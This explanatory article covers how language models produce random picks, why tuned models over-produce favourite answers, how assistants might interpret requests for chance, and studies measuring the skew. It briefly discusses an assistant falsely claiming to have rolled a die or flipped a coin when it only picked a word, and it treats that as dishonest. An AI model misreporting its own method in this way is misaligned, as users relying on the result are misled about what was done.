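# How an AI assistant should respond when a user wants a random sample

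## What a random sample is and how a language model produces an answer

A random sample is one or more outcomes picked by chance from a set of possibilities, each with its own probability. People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT for one, and a simple request is for a random number from 1 to 10. If the assistant replies 7, nobody can prove that reply wrong, because a fair ten-sided die lands on 7 one time in ten, as it does on every other number. A fault would show only over many replies. Five separate requests that all returned 7 would already suggest a fault, since five rolls of a fair die all land on 7 only once in 100,000 tries.

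Knuth writes in *The Art of Computer Programming* that, in a sense, a single number such as 2 can't be random. There are only sequences of independent random numbers with a specified distribution. Each number in such a sequence came up by chance, had nothing to do with the others, and had a set probability of falling in any given range. The philosopher Rescher argues in *The Concept of Randomness* that we can't say whether 1 is a randomly selected member of the set 1, 2, 7, 8, 13 until we know how it was selected. He treats randomness as a property of selection procedures and the sequences they produce, never of a single selection.

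Rescher also ties randomness to what people know. He calls a selection strictly random if the available evidence supports predicting any one outcome as well as any other. If an assistant nearly always answers 7, its selections could meet this definition for a new user but not for anyone who has used it for a week. This is a serious defect in a raffle, because a person who knows that the assistant favors 7 will buy ticket 7.

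A random sample can be drawn without a physical source of chance such as dice or radioactive decay. A pseudo-random generator is a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that behave like random ones, although the seed fixes all of them in advance. Knuth reports that such numbers have worked well in nearly every application, with lotteries as an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* makes the similar point that in statistics, a representative sample may support reliable inferences even if it wasn't selected by genuine chance. A user of an assistant usually needs a sample with the right proportions and no usable pattern.

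### From scores to a reply

A language model, the program at the core of an AI assistant, writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or numbers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the steps. The model takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The cycle repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end.

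A setting called temperature changes the odds before the draw. The software divides every logit u by the temperature τ first, so that the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four tokens that might follow "So long and thanks for". The tokens' logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

| Token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
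|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more probable, until the software in effect always picks it and the same prompt always produces the same reply. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of the four tokens more equal.

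Each time the software draws a token, it chooses at random, but according to probabilities the model learned in training. Suppose a model asked for a number from 1 to 10 gives the token 7 a probability of 0.97 and splits the remaining 0.03 evenly among the other nine numbers. Even if the software draws flawlessly, about 97 of every 100 users will see a 7. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) also attributes the error to the model's probabilities, not to the sampling step.

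Raising the temperature only partly evens out the probabilities. In the imagined model, a temperature of 2 lowers the share of 7s to about 65%, and a temperature of 10 still leaves it at about 16%. These figures make the method look better than it is, because a real vocabulary holds many thousands of tokens besides the ten numbers. Jurafsky and Martin warn that odd tokens, though individually rare, are together likely enough to produce weird sentences even under ordinary sampling, and a high temperature makes them more likely. Temperature also never changes the ranking of tokens. If a user wants a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and the model leans toward heads, no temperature will produce that result, because the flattest possible distribution is an even split.

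### Where the odds come from

Developers first pre-train a language model on massive amounts of data, which produces a base model, and then refine it in post-training (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in text, and the training procedure penalizes it more when it gave less probability to the token that came next. A base model's probabilities therefore reflect how people write, and people use some numbers more than others. Numbers ending in 5, for example, appear more often in large training datasets than numbers ending in 7 (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*).

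Post-training turns the base model into a tuned model, the kind that people talk to as an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two parts. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment trains it to produce the better of two candidate responses, usually as judged by people. Developers also reward the model for correct answers to math and coding problems, where software can check the result.

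Arabi and colleagues note that standard post-training rewards score each response individually, whereas a distribution is a property of many draws. A rater who sees the reply 7 can't tell whether the model gives it to one user in ten or to all of them, and would score it the same in either case. Ordinary post-training therefore has no mechanism for correcting a model that gives some answers too often, and in practice tuned models do strongly favor certain answers.

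### Target and outcome distributions

Measuring how lopsided a model is requires two lists of probabilities. The first is the target distribution, which is the probability each outcome should have under the user's request. If the user asks for a random number from 1 to 10 and says nothing more, each number should have probability 0.1. This follows the convention, stated by Knuth, of assuming a uniform distribution unless someone specifies another. Sometimes the request itself specifies one. In an example from Lovering and colleagues, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, so a model completing the story should have him pull out blue with probability 98/197, just under one half.

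The second list, the outcome distribution, gives the actual probability of each outcome when the model answers a fixed request. "7", "Seven" and "How about 7?" all mean 7, so Arabi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all replies that state the same outcome. A reply of 12, or a reply with no number, goes into an extra category whose target probability is zero.

Many current assistants write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The software then makes hundreds of random choices, whereas giving a number alone may take only one. These extra choices may not make the answer vary, since a thousand differently worded chains of thought can all end in 7. The outcome distribution depends only on how often each final answer occurs.

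A model has distributional calibration when its outcome distribution matches the target distribution. Arabi and colleagues call an outcome over-produced if the model gives it more probability than the target does, and under-produced if it gives less. The imagined model over-produces 7 and under-produces the other nine numbers.

### One request at a time or many at once

Seeing an outcome distribution requires collecting draws, which can be done in two quite different ways. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) distinguished them early on in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, and Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) built their experiment around them in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*.

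With independent requests, the tester sends the same prompt many times in fresh conversations and takes one draw from each. Zhao and colleagues send a prompt 1,000 times that asks for exactly one random number from a named distribution and no other text. The model starts from the same text each time, so every reply comes from the same outcome distribution. The same is true when a thousand strangers each send the same prompt once. Lovering and colleagues describe a problem that can arise in this case, in which a model always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Each diner gets a good recommendation, but the pattern is unfair to the other restaurants.

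In batch generation, the model writes many draws in a single reply to one prompt. It computes each number from text that includes the earlier ones, so the probabilities change as the list grows. A model that has just written three 7s can then favor other numbers, which helps balance the sample, but small deviations may also accumulate over a long list. Zhao and colleagues call these effects correction and drift. Asking for another number in the same conversation is closer to this case than to the first, since the earlier answer is still in the text.

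A batch can have perfect proportions and still not be random. If the numbers 1 to 10 are listed in order ten times, each number makes up exactly 10% of the list, but the next entry is always predictable. The logician Alonzo Church's definition of a random sequence, which Rescher presents, excludes such lists because it requires the frequencies to stay the same in every subsequence that a calculable rule can pick out. Here, the rule "take every tenth number" picks out only 10s. Exactly even proportions are also a little suspicious. Knuth remarks that a truly random sequence of a million digits will very seldom contain exactly 100,000 of each.

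### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance (TV) puts a number on the gap between two distributions p and q. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. The imagined model picks 7 with probability 0.97, and the target is 0.1, so the difference is 0.87. Each of the other nine numbers has a probability of about 0.0033 instead of 0.1, and those nine shortfalls also add up to 0.87. The total is 1.74, and half of that is 0.87. This means that 87 of every 100 replies would have to change from 7 to some other number to make the distribution uniform.

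That calculation uses the model's exact probabilities. A tester usually has only a finite set of replies, which will rarely match the target exactly even if the sampler draws from it perfectly. A fair coin flipped 100 times lands heads exactly 50 times only about 8% of the time. If it lands heads 46 times, the TV from an even split is 0.04, which is also the average over many runs of 100 flips.

The gap grows with the number of possible outcomes. In 100 draws from the integers 1 to 100, a perfectly even result would contain each integer once, so only the integers that never appear fall short, and the TV equals their share of the 100. A given integer misses all 100 draws with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. The average TV of a perfect sampler is therefore also about 0.37, which would be a very poor result for a coin. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated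 Text* (2026) proves that this average is at most √d/(2√n) for n draws from d possible outcomes. This bound is 0.07 for the coin and 0.5 for the integers, somewhat above the true averages. Halving it takes four times as many draws.

A single reply to a request for a number from 1 to 10 has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.9 from uniform, whatever the number is. TV computed from one reply therefore can't distinguish a fair ten-sided die from a model that always outputs 7.

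Arabi and colleagues account for this by reporting excess TV, which is the measured TV minus a perfect sampler's average TV over the same number of draws. They estimate that average by simulation. A measured TV of 0.37 over 100 draws then becomes an excess of 0.33 for the coin and roughly zero for the integers 1 to 100. A perfect sampler has an excess TV of about zero, which can fall slightly below zero by chance.

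Excess TV compares a model's measured TV with a perfect sampler's, which is slightly different from estimating the true distance. Over 100 replies, the imagined model would show a measured TV of about 0.87 against about 0.12 for a perfect sampler, an excess of 0.75. Over 1,000 replies, the perfect sampler's figure drops to about 0.04 and the excess rises to 0.83, although the model has not changed. Anyone who quotes an excess TV should therefore also give the number of draws. More draws reduce the noise but, as Zhao and colleagues point out for independent requests, they don't remove a fixed mismatch between the model and the target.

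TV ignores order, so a list that repeats 1 to 10 in sequence scores a perfect 0. Detecting that kind of pattern takes separate statistical tests. TV also treats all wrong outcomes alike, so saying 6 too often counts the same as saying 1 too often. Zhao and colleagues mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the numbers are.

### The other meaning of calibration

In most writing about AI, calibration refers to confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) explains that when a calibrated model gives answers a 90% probability, 90% of them are right. That definition requires a correct answer, but a request for a random number from 1 to 10 has no single correct answer because any number in that range is a valid draw.

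An assistant can have either kind of calibration without the other. It may state, correctly and with full confidence, that each of the ten numbers has a 10% chance, and still say 7 to everyone. Another may simulate coin flips perfectly but be far too confident about medieval history. The two kinds also call for different behavior. Lovering and colleagues contrast a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower stands, which has one good ending, with a sentence about how a weighted coin landed, which has two. An assistant asked a hundred times where the Eiffel Tower stands should say Paris every time. Renda and colleagues therefore consider the usual calibration insufficient for judging a model's output distribution, and a good score on a confidence test is no evidence that an assistant can simulate a coin flip.

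## Working out what the user is asking for

The assistant has to get the target distribution from the request, but users rarely state one. They write "pick one", "surprise me" or "a random city" and leave the assistant to work out which outcomes count and how likely each should be. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, divide such requests into two kinds. When the options are known, the model has to match a stated or implied distribution over them. When the request is open-ended, such as inventing names or brainstorming, the model has to vary its answers without making them worse. The table below divides requests more finely.

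| Kind of request | Example | Target distribution | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pick from listed options | "Ana, Ben or Chloe, at random" | One third each | Names one person, regardless of the order of the list |
| Pick with stated odds | "Say yes with 70% probability, otherwise no" | 0.7 and 0.3 | Says no to about 30 users in 100 |
| Pick from an open set | "A random city" | Implied: a wide spread over cities the user would accept | Names a real city, and seldom the same one to different users |
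| Several drafts or ideas | "Five names for my café" | No fixed probabilities | Gives five usable names built on different ideas |
| Draw from a population | "Answer as a random US voter" | Each view as common as it is among voters | Gives one voter's answer, not a summary of all voters |
| Password or prize draw | "Draw a winner from these 40 entries" | Every entry equally likely, even to someone who knows the assistant well | Uses a secure generator or sends the user to one |

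When a user asks an assistant to say yes with 70% probability, the assistant may mistakenly say yes because it is the likelier answer. Each reply looks fine on its own, but every user gets a yes, and the total variation distance from the target distribution is 0.3.

Open sets are harder to sample from because nobody has written down the options. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant can't hand a request such as "tell me a random city" to an external random number generator, since the distribution can be implicit and the valid answers can't be listed in advance. This applies more to some requests than others. The paper's test prompts ask for medical concepts, which have no agreed list, but also for chemical elements, of which there are 118. An assistant should check whether a list exists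 before it treats a set as open.

### Why people want chance

People ask for a random choice because they want it to be impartial, unpredictable, representative or varied. A sampler can meet one of these aims while failing another.

Two flatmates who ask for a coin flip to decide who does the dishes want an impartial result, one that neither they nor the assistant steered. This is a fairly weak demand. Even an assistant that always picks the first name on a list is impartial if somebody shuffled the list beforehand, but it stops being impartial once the person who writes the list knows that it always picks the first name.

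Unpredictability matters when someone could gain by guessing the result. The safest strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, in an unpredictable order. If a player chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If a player cycles through the three moves, an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round.

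For secrets such as passwords, the probability of the most likely outcome matters more than how close the overall distribution is to uniform. Suppose an assistant gives perfectly random passwords to 99% of users and the same fixed password to the remaining 1%. The total variation distance from uniform is only about 0.01, which would be excellent for a coin. But an attacker who learns the fixed password can open one in every hundred accounts with a single guess per account.

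Someone who simulates a survey wants a representative sample. Misaki and Akiba list simulating human behavior and collective opinion among the uses that need faithful sampling. If 60% of voters support a measure, the simulated voters should split 60 to 40. A model that always gives the most common view makes the vote unanimous, and one that gives both answers equally often makes it a tie. The sample doesn't need to be unpredictable, so a list with exactly 60 supporters and 40 opponents, in any order, serves the user at least as well as 100 independent draws.

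When a user wants variety, the assistant should avoid repetition, which independent random draws often produce. Five independent draws from a pool of 20 equally likely names contain at least one duplicate about 42% of the time, and a user who asked for five names for a café would regard a duplicate as a mistake. Misaki and Akiba mention that variety also helps systems that generate many candidate solutions to a problem and keep the best, since near-copies add little to the search.

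### Random over what?

A user who clearly wants a uniform random sample may not have said which things should be equally likely. If every US resident is equally likely to be picked, the person will be from California about 12% of the time and from Wyoming under 0.2% of the time. If each of the 50 states is equally likely, both states come up 2% of the time. The total variation distance between these two distributions is about 0.36, by recent population estimates. A tester who had residents in mind would therefore mark down a flawless sampler of states, and vice versa.

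The same distinction applies to many everyday requests. A random word from a dictionary is probably one the user has rarely seen, while a random word from a newspaper is quite likely to be "the" or "of". A random first name may come from a list of names, each equally likely, or from a list of people, in which common names recur. A novelist who needs a name for a Norwegian electrician born in 1980 wants the second list, restricted to Norwegian men or women of about that age. A programmer testing whether a form accepts unusual names may do better with the first.

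Knuth's convention of assuming a uniform distribution doesn't settle such cases, because a distribution that is uniform over one quantity can be uneven over another. For example, a random square with sides of up to 2 meters has a side shorter than 1 meter half the time if every side length is equally likely, but only a quarter of the time if every area is equally likely. If a user asks for "a random whole number" with no limits, the assistant has to choose a range, because equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1.

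The user's purpose usually determines the reference set, which is the group to sample from. For "a random state for my daughter's geography quiz", the assistant should give all 50 states an equal chance, since the daughter has to learn Wyoming as well as the more populous states. For "Make up a random American for my marketing test", it should sample from US residents. If the user doesn't give a purpose, the noun is the best guide, so someone who asks for a state probably means one of the 50 states.

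### When to assume, when to say so and when to ask

The October 27 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, says the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question (OpenAI, 2025). Instead of asking a trivial question, the assistant may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that it can cover a different Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should find out which of three teams the user means, unless its memory of the user already makes this clear.

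OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026, but kept the general approach. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version discusses following both the letter and the spirit of instructions at greater length. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the plausible readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed.

Most requests for a random pick don't need a clarifying question. If a user says "Pick a random number", the assistant can answer "From 1 to 100: 62", which states the range it assumed. If the possible interpretations differ a lot but a wrong guess would do little harm, the assistant can choose one and say which it used, as in "Ohio, counting every state equally", provided it drew the state that way.

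If the assistant misjudges which Rochester a user means, it can correct its answer, but repeating a random draw may not repair a wrong assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an even chance of winning, and the organizer dislikes Ben. If Ben wins, the organizer says the draw should have followed some other rule and asks for a new one. Ben now has to win twice, so his overall chance falls from one half to one quarter, although both draws were fair. When other people have a stake in the result, the assistant should therefore settle the rule before it draws. For a raffle, it should ask whether to enter each person once or each ticket once.

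In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models that when a program will read the reply, they should output exactly what the developer asked for, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. A developer who sends "output only the number" will get neither a question nor a stated assumption, so the prompt should specify the range, the odds and whether numbers can repeat.

Context can help an assistant interpret a request, but it can also mislead. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralize from context or let it override the details of a request. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's love of Lisbon may use that fact when suggesting a weekend trip, but should ignore it when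 the user wants a random city for a quiz.

#### "Another one"

A request for another draw doesn't specify whether the earlier result can come up again. "Roll again" allows repeats because each roll is independent, so one time in six the second roll should match the first. "Another name for the café" means a different name. "Another card" means one that hasn't been drawn since the deck was last shuffled. "Another winner" normally means a different person, since the same person seldom wins both first and second prize.

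An assistant that habitually avoids repeats will simulate dice incorrectly. If it picks evenly among the five other faces each time, every face still appears a sixth of the time in the long run, so simple counts won't reveal the error. But the same face never comes up twice in a row, which ruins any board game that rewards doubles, and the players can always rule out one face in advance. When a user asks for "another number from 1 to 10" with no further context, allowing repeats is the more literal reading of a random number, and a brief "repeats allowed" explains why a 4 might appear twice. If the user has ruled out repeats and the set runs out, the assistant should say so before starting again.

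"Another one" can also mean that the user disliked the first answer. If the assistant had suggested a café name, the request is feedback, and the next name should be less like the rejected one. A user who says it after a coin flip may be trying to get the side they prefer. The assistant can flip again if the result affects only the user, but it shouldn't present the second flip to a third party as the only one.

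#### When "random" doesn't mean random

People often use the word "random" loosely. Someone who asks for "a random movie for tonight" probably wants a recommendation without much deliberation. They probably don't want every film ever made to have an equal chance, since most would be obscure, hard to find or in a language they don't speak. The assistant should pick one of the many good films that would suit the evening. Different users should still get different films, for the reason Lovering and colleagues gave about restaurants.

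The verb in a request is limited evidence of whether the user wants a random sample. Baldelli and colleagues vary the wording of their 102 open-ended prompts among "Think of", "Choose", "Name" and "Pick". In conversation, "Name a city in France" may only be a test of knowledge, and Paris is then a good answer every time. "Pick a city in France for us" might be a request for a random draw or for advice. The user's plans for the answer are better evidence than the wording. If those plans remain unclear, the assistant can make one sensible suggestion and offer to draw at random, which covers both readings.

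### Being honest about the method

An assistant asked to flip a coin can arrive at "tails" by running a program that calls a random number generator, working through a procedure in its chain of thought, or just writing the word. Just writing the word still involves some chance, but the odds may heavily favor one side. The user sees the same word in each case and can't tell which method the assistant used.

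The assistant should not report an event that didn't happen. "I rolled a die and got 4" is false if there was no die and no program that stood in for one. The assistant should also say when a pick is arbitrary. Both requirements follow fairly directly from the honesty rules in OpenAI's 2025 version, although those rules concern statements in general and not random choice. They barred the assistant from making intentionally untrue statements, including white lies, and from withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. They also required it to be forthright about its capabilities and actions.

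In one example from the same document, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is "Oh no, I'm flipping an imaginary coin and landing on: YES". The reply is honest because, with the word "imaginary", nobody would take it as a report of a real flip. But the example is about staying neutral under pressure, and it doesn't require the coin to land on NO half the time.

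An assistant may invent more in fiction. OpenAI allowed invented statistics for a satirical article, on the ground that a user with no reasonable expectation of truth isn't deceived. By the same reasoning, an assistant running a fantasy game may describe dice clattering across a tavern table. The players know there is no table, but they still rely on the odds when they decide whether to fight the dragon, so the roll itself should be fair.

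The nearest precedent for passwords is an example about hashes, which are codes that a program computes from a piece of text. If a user asks for a hash the assistant hasn't memorized, the assistant should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a dedicated tool. In that example, an unhedged wrong hash is worse than a hedged one. A password the assistant made up is similar, since it looks right and the user can't see its weakness.

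| Situation | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for the dishes, no tools | "Tails. That's just my pick, not a real flip." | "I flipped a coin and it came up tails!" |
| Coin flip, after running a generator | "Tails, from a random number generator." | "As an AI, I can't make random choices." |
| Prize draw, rule unclear | "Is it one entry per person or one per ticket? I'll draw once you tell me." | "Congratulations, Maria!" |
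| New password, no tools | "Use your password manager's generator. One I make up could be guessable." | "Here's a secure, truly random password." |
| "A random movie for tonight" | "*Paddington 2*: funny, warm and under two hours." | "Which database of films should I sample from?" |
| "Was that number really random?", after an arbitrary pick | "No. I picked it without a generator, so some numbers were likelier than others." | "Yes, every number had the same chance." |

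One objection is that such disclosures are tedious when little is at stake. Someone who asks for a dozen coin flips during a card game doesn't want a remark about sampling with each flip. OpenAI's 2025 version partly supports this objection. It told the assistant to avoid redundant text and, as a rule of thumb, to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does.

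The objection doesn't apply to the ban on false reports, because "Tails" is shorter than "I flipped a coin and got tails". It applies more to volunteering that a pick was arbitrary, but a user who asks for a flip and reads only "Tails" will assume that something like a flip took place. If the assistant answers heads nine times in ten, and two colleagues use it every day to decide who pays for lunch, whoever calls heads will pay much less often. The assistant should warn users who rely on it repeatedly like this, though a single flip doesn't need a warning.

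A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to say briefly the first time that the choice isn't random ("my pick, not a real flip") and not mention it again unless the stakes rise. If money, safety or another person's claim depends on the result, the assistant should always disclose that a pick is arbitrary, and preferably decline to make one. An assistant that can run code can make a real random draw instead, which takes only a moment and needs no such disclosure.

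### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI's current rules rest on five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions, beyond interpreting specific instructions. Newsroom America summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Falsely claiming to have rolled a die conflicts with this value because it misrepresents what the model did. This is an inference from a general principle, as is everything above that applies OpenAI's rules to draws, except the imaginary coin.

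The 2025 version had a guideline called "Be creative", which called for delightful surprise in brainstorming and similar work, and for not always choosing the safest or most predictable option. In its example, about naming a podcast on Las Vegas real estate, "The House Always Wins" was a good title and "vegas living" was a cliché. The guideline concerns the quality of a single reply, so an assistant could follow it and still suggest "The House Always Wins" to every user who made that request. It may also no longer apply, since *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version drops most style rules.

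Anthropic sets out its expectations for its assistant, Claude, in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which fits both the movie for tonight and the raffle. Anthropic also asks Claude not to tell even white lies, but this standard covers only sincere assertions, so Claude may describe clattering dice in a game the user has set up. These, too, are general principles, and applying them to random picks is an inference.

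Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which policy would serve them best overall. This comes close to the idea of an outcome distribution. Anthropic intends the exercise mainly for requests that a few senders might misuse, but it suits random picks just as well. If a thousand people ask for a number from 1 to 10, the best policy gives each number to about a hundred of them.

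## How far tuned models' picks are from random

Tuned models fall far short of that policy. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, received 200 independent requests for a uniformly random number from 1 to 10. It answered 7 in 97% of its replies, and six of the ten numbers never appeared. The imagined model that picks 7 with probability 0.97 is therefore realistic. Hopkins, Renda and Carbin had already reported in 2023 that language models struggle to produce reasonable distributions.

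GPT-4o's picks were also skewed in the other formats. It chose 42 in 78% of its picks from 1 to 100, G in 47% of its picks from the alphabet, and heads in 85% of its coin flips. Its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, about half of the interval.

Forbidding a model's favorite answer can shift the bias to another answer. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it never did in 200 tries, but it picked 37 in 52% of them. The total variation distance (TV) from an even spread over the other 99 numbers was 0.85, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.27 with that many draws. Forbidding 7 in the range from 1 to 10 moved most answers to 3. Only letter picks improved much. With G forbidden, the new favorite, K, made up 15.5% of the picks.

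The same tests on five other tuned models gave mixed results. The last column of the table shows the results when the models were told to give one answer with 70% probability and another with 30%.

| Model | Released | Favorite from 1 to 100 | Its share of picks | Different numbers in 200 picks | Fair coin: share of the commoner side | 70/30 split: share of the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
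| GPT-4o | 2024 | 42 | 78% | 15 | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 53 | 89% | 4 | 77% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 42 | 91% | 8 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 70% | 77% |

A perfect sampler would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 picks, and its most common number would make up about 3% of them. GPT-5.4 came closest, but 73 still came up more than three times as often as that. Newer models weren't always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number all 200 times. A model could also do well on one test and badly on another. Gemini 3 Flash's coin flips were nearly fair, but it chose 42 in nine picks out of ten. GPT-4o's coin figure in the table comes from a different prompt than the 85% above, so the wording of the request matters too.

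OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, and the newer models' most frequent picks may differ. Anyone who relies on a particular model would need to test it.

### When the prompt states the odds

A model's picks can be far from random even when the user states the odds. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. The model used the stated odds only to choose the more likely answer.

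Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, so it avoided the excluded numbers but never gave 5. When three options were assigned probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it gave the same answer in 98% of replies. GPT-5.4 came fairly close on the 70/30 split, but with these three options it gave the same answer in 94.5% of replies.

In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o's logit for A (the score from which the software computes A's probability) exceeded its logit for B by 14.75, so A was about 2.5 million times as likely as B. When the prompt didn't mention odds, the gap was 6.5 and A was about 665 times as likely, so stating the odds made the choice more lopsided. Temperature divides the gap, so a temperature of about 17 would in principle restore a 70/30 split, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

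Zhao and colleagues found similar errors when the random choice was part of a writing task. They had six models each write 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat, one per request. The prompt specified exact targets for gender, ethnicity and height, and equal shares of seven coat colors.

- Llama 3.3 (2024) made 96% of the coats green.
- GPT-4o made 75% of the people men, against a target of 49.5%, while Llama 4 Scout (2025) made 97.2% of them women.
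- GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%, and made 33.5% of the people Asian, although the target was 6.5%.
- Heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but every model's figure was under 6 cm, and Llama 3.3's was under 1 cm.

Because the models err in opposite directions, a developer can't write one correction that suits all of them.

Simulated surveys have the same problem. A researcher typically describes a respondent by traits such as age, sex and income, asks the model to answer as that person, and repeats this with many descriptions. Jang and colleagues paired respondents with opinion questions that each had five possible answers, and gave each of 100 pairs to GPT-4o 50 times. For 57 of the pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

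Some repetition is reasonable, because a real person asked the same question again would often give the same answer. But a description with six demographic facts fits many people, who disagree with each other. The pooled answers are stronger evidence of a fault. Over 100 questions, with 100 simulated respondents each, they had an average TV of 0.46 from the answers of real respondents to Pew Research Center surveys. Matching the demographics of the people who had answered each question didn't reduce the TV, which was then 0.48.

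### The order of the options

When a user supplies the options, their order can matter as much as their content. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose uniformly at random from left, right, up, down and fire, and the models favored up. When the researchers reordered the list as up, down, left, right and fire, the models favored left and right. The favored words were third or fourth in both lists. Someone who asks an assistant to draw a winner from a short list of names can therefore change the odds by rearranging the names.

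The same pattern appears in quizzes. When Gu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options, the models usually made C the correct answer. The prompt didn't ask for a random position, so this result alone doesn't show that the models fail to follow an instruction.

Zhao and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 medical questions each and asked for the correct answers to be spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but all six had a clear bias. GPT-OSS-120B (2025) put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in only 5.5%. A student who knew no medicine could expect to score about 55% on a quiz by GPT-OSS-120B by always choosing C.

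#### The server patrol

Gu and colleagues worked out how much harm such a bias does when someone is trying to exploit it. In their test, the model acts as a security agent that chooses which of four servers, A, B, C or D, to inspect. They explained in the prompt that an attacker adapts to the agent's behavior, so each server should have the same probability of inspection. They sent this prompt 1,024 times as independent requests to each of three Gemini models.

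The attacker picks one server, and the attack succeeds unless the agent is inspecting that server. An attacker who has learned the agent's habits will choose the server it inspects least. If the agent inspects the servers with probabilities p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D, the attack then succeeds with probability

1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

An even choice gives 1 − 0.25, or 75%. The agent can't do better, because the smallest of four shares that add up to 1 is at most a quarter.

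Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) inspected C in 70.0% of requests and B in 29.7%. It inspected A twice and D once, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The figure was also 99.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) and 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the worst cases, the agent's chance of blocking an attack fell from one in four to about one in a thousand.

These figures assume an attacker who has watched long enough to learn the odds. An attacker who picks a server at random succeeds 75% of the time whatever the agent does, so the extra damage comes entirely from the agent being predictable, not from too few inspections.

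Ranking these risks by total variation distance (TV) would not have worked well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's TV from an even choice is about 0.50. An agent that divided its inspections evenly among three servers and never inspected the fourth would have a TV of 0.25, but an attacker who knew this could attack the fourth server every time without being caught.

Telling the model the right strategy doesn't solve the problem, since the prompt already did that. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues found the same problem in rock-paper-scissors. Language models correctly state that a player should choose each move a third of the time, but their own moves deviate from that rule.

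### Language, temperature and reasoning

The number a model picks most often can change with the language of the prompt. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models, all released by early 2025, for a random number between 1 and 5, 1 and 10, or 1 and 100. He used seven languages and six temperatures, and made 100 independent requests for each combination of model, range, language and temperature, for a total of 75,600.

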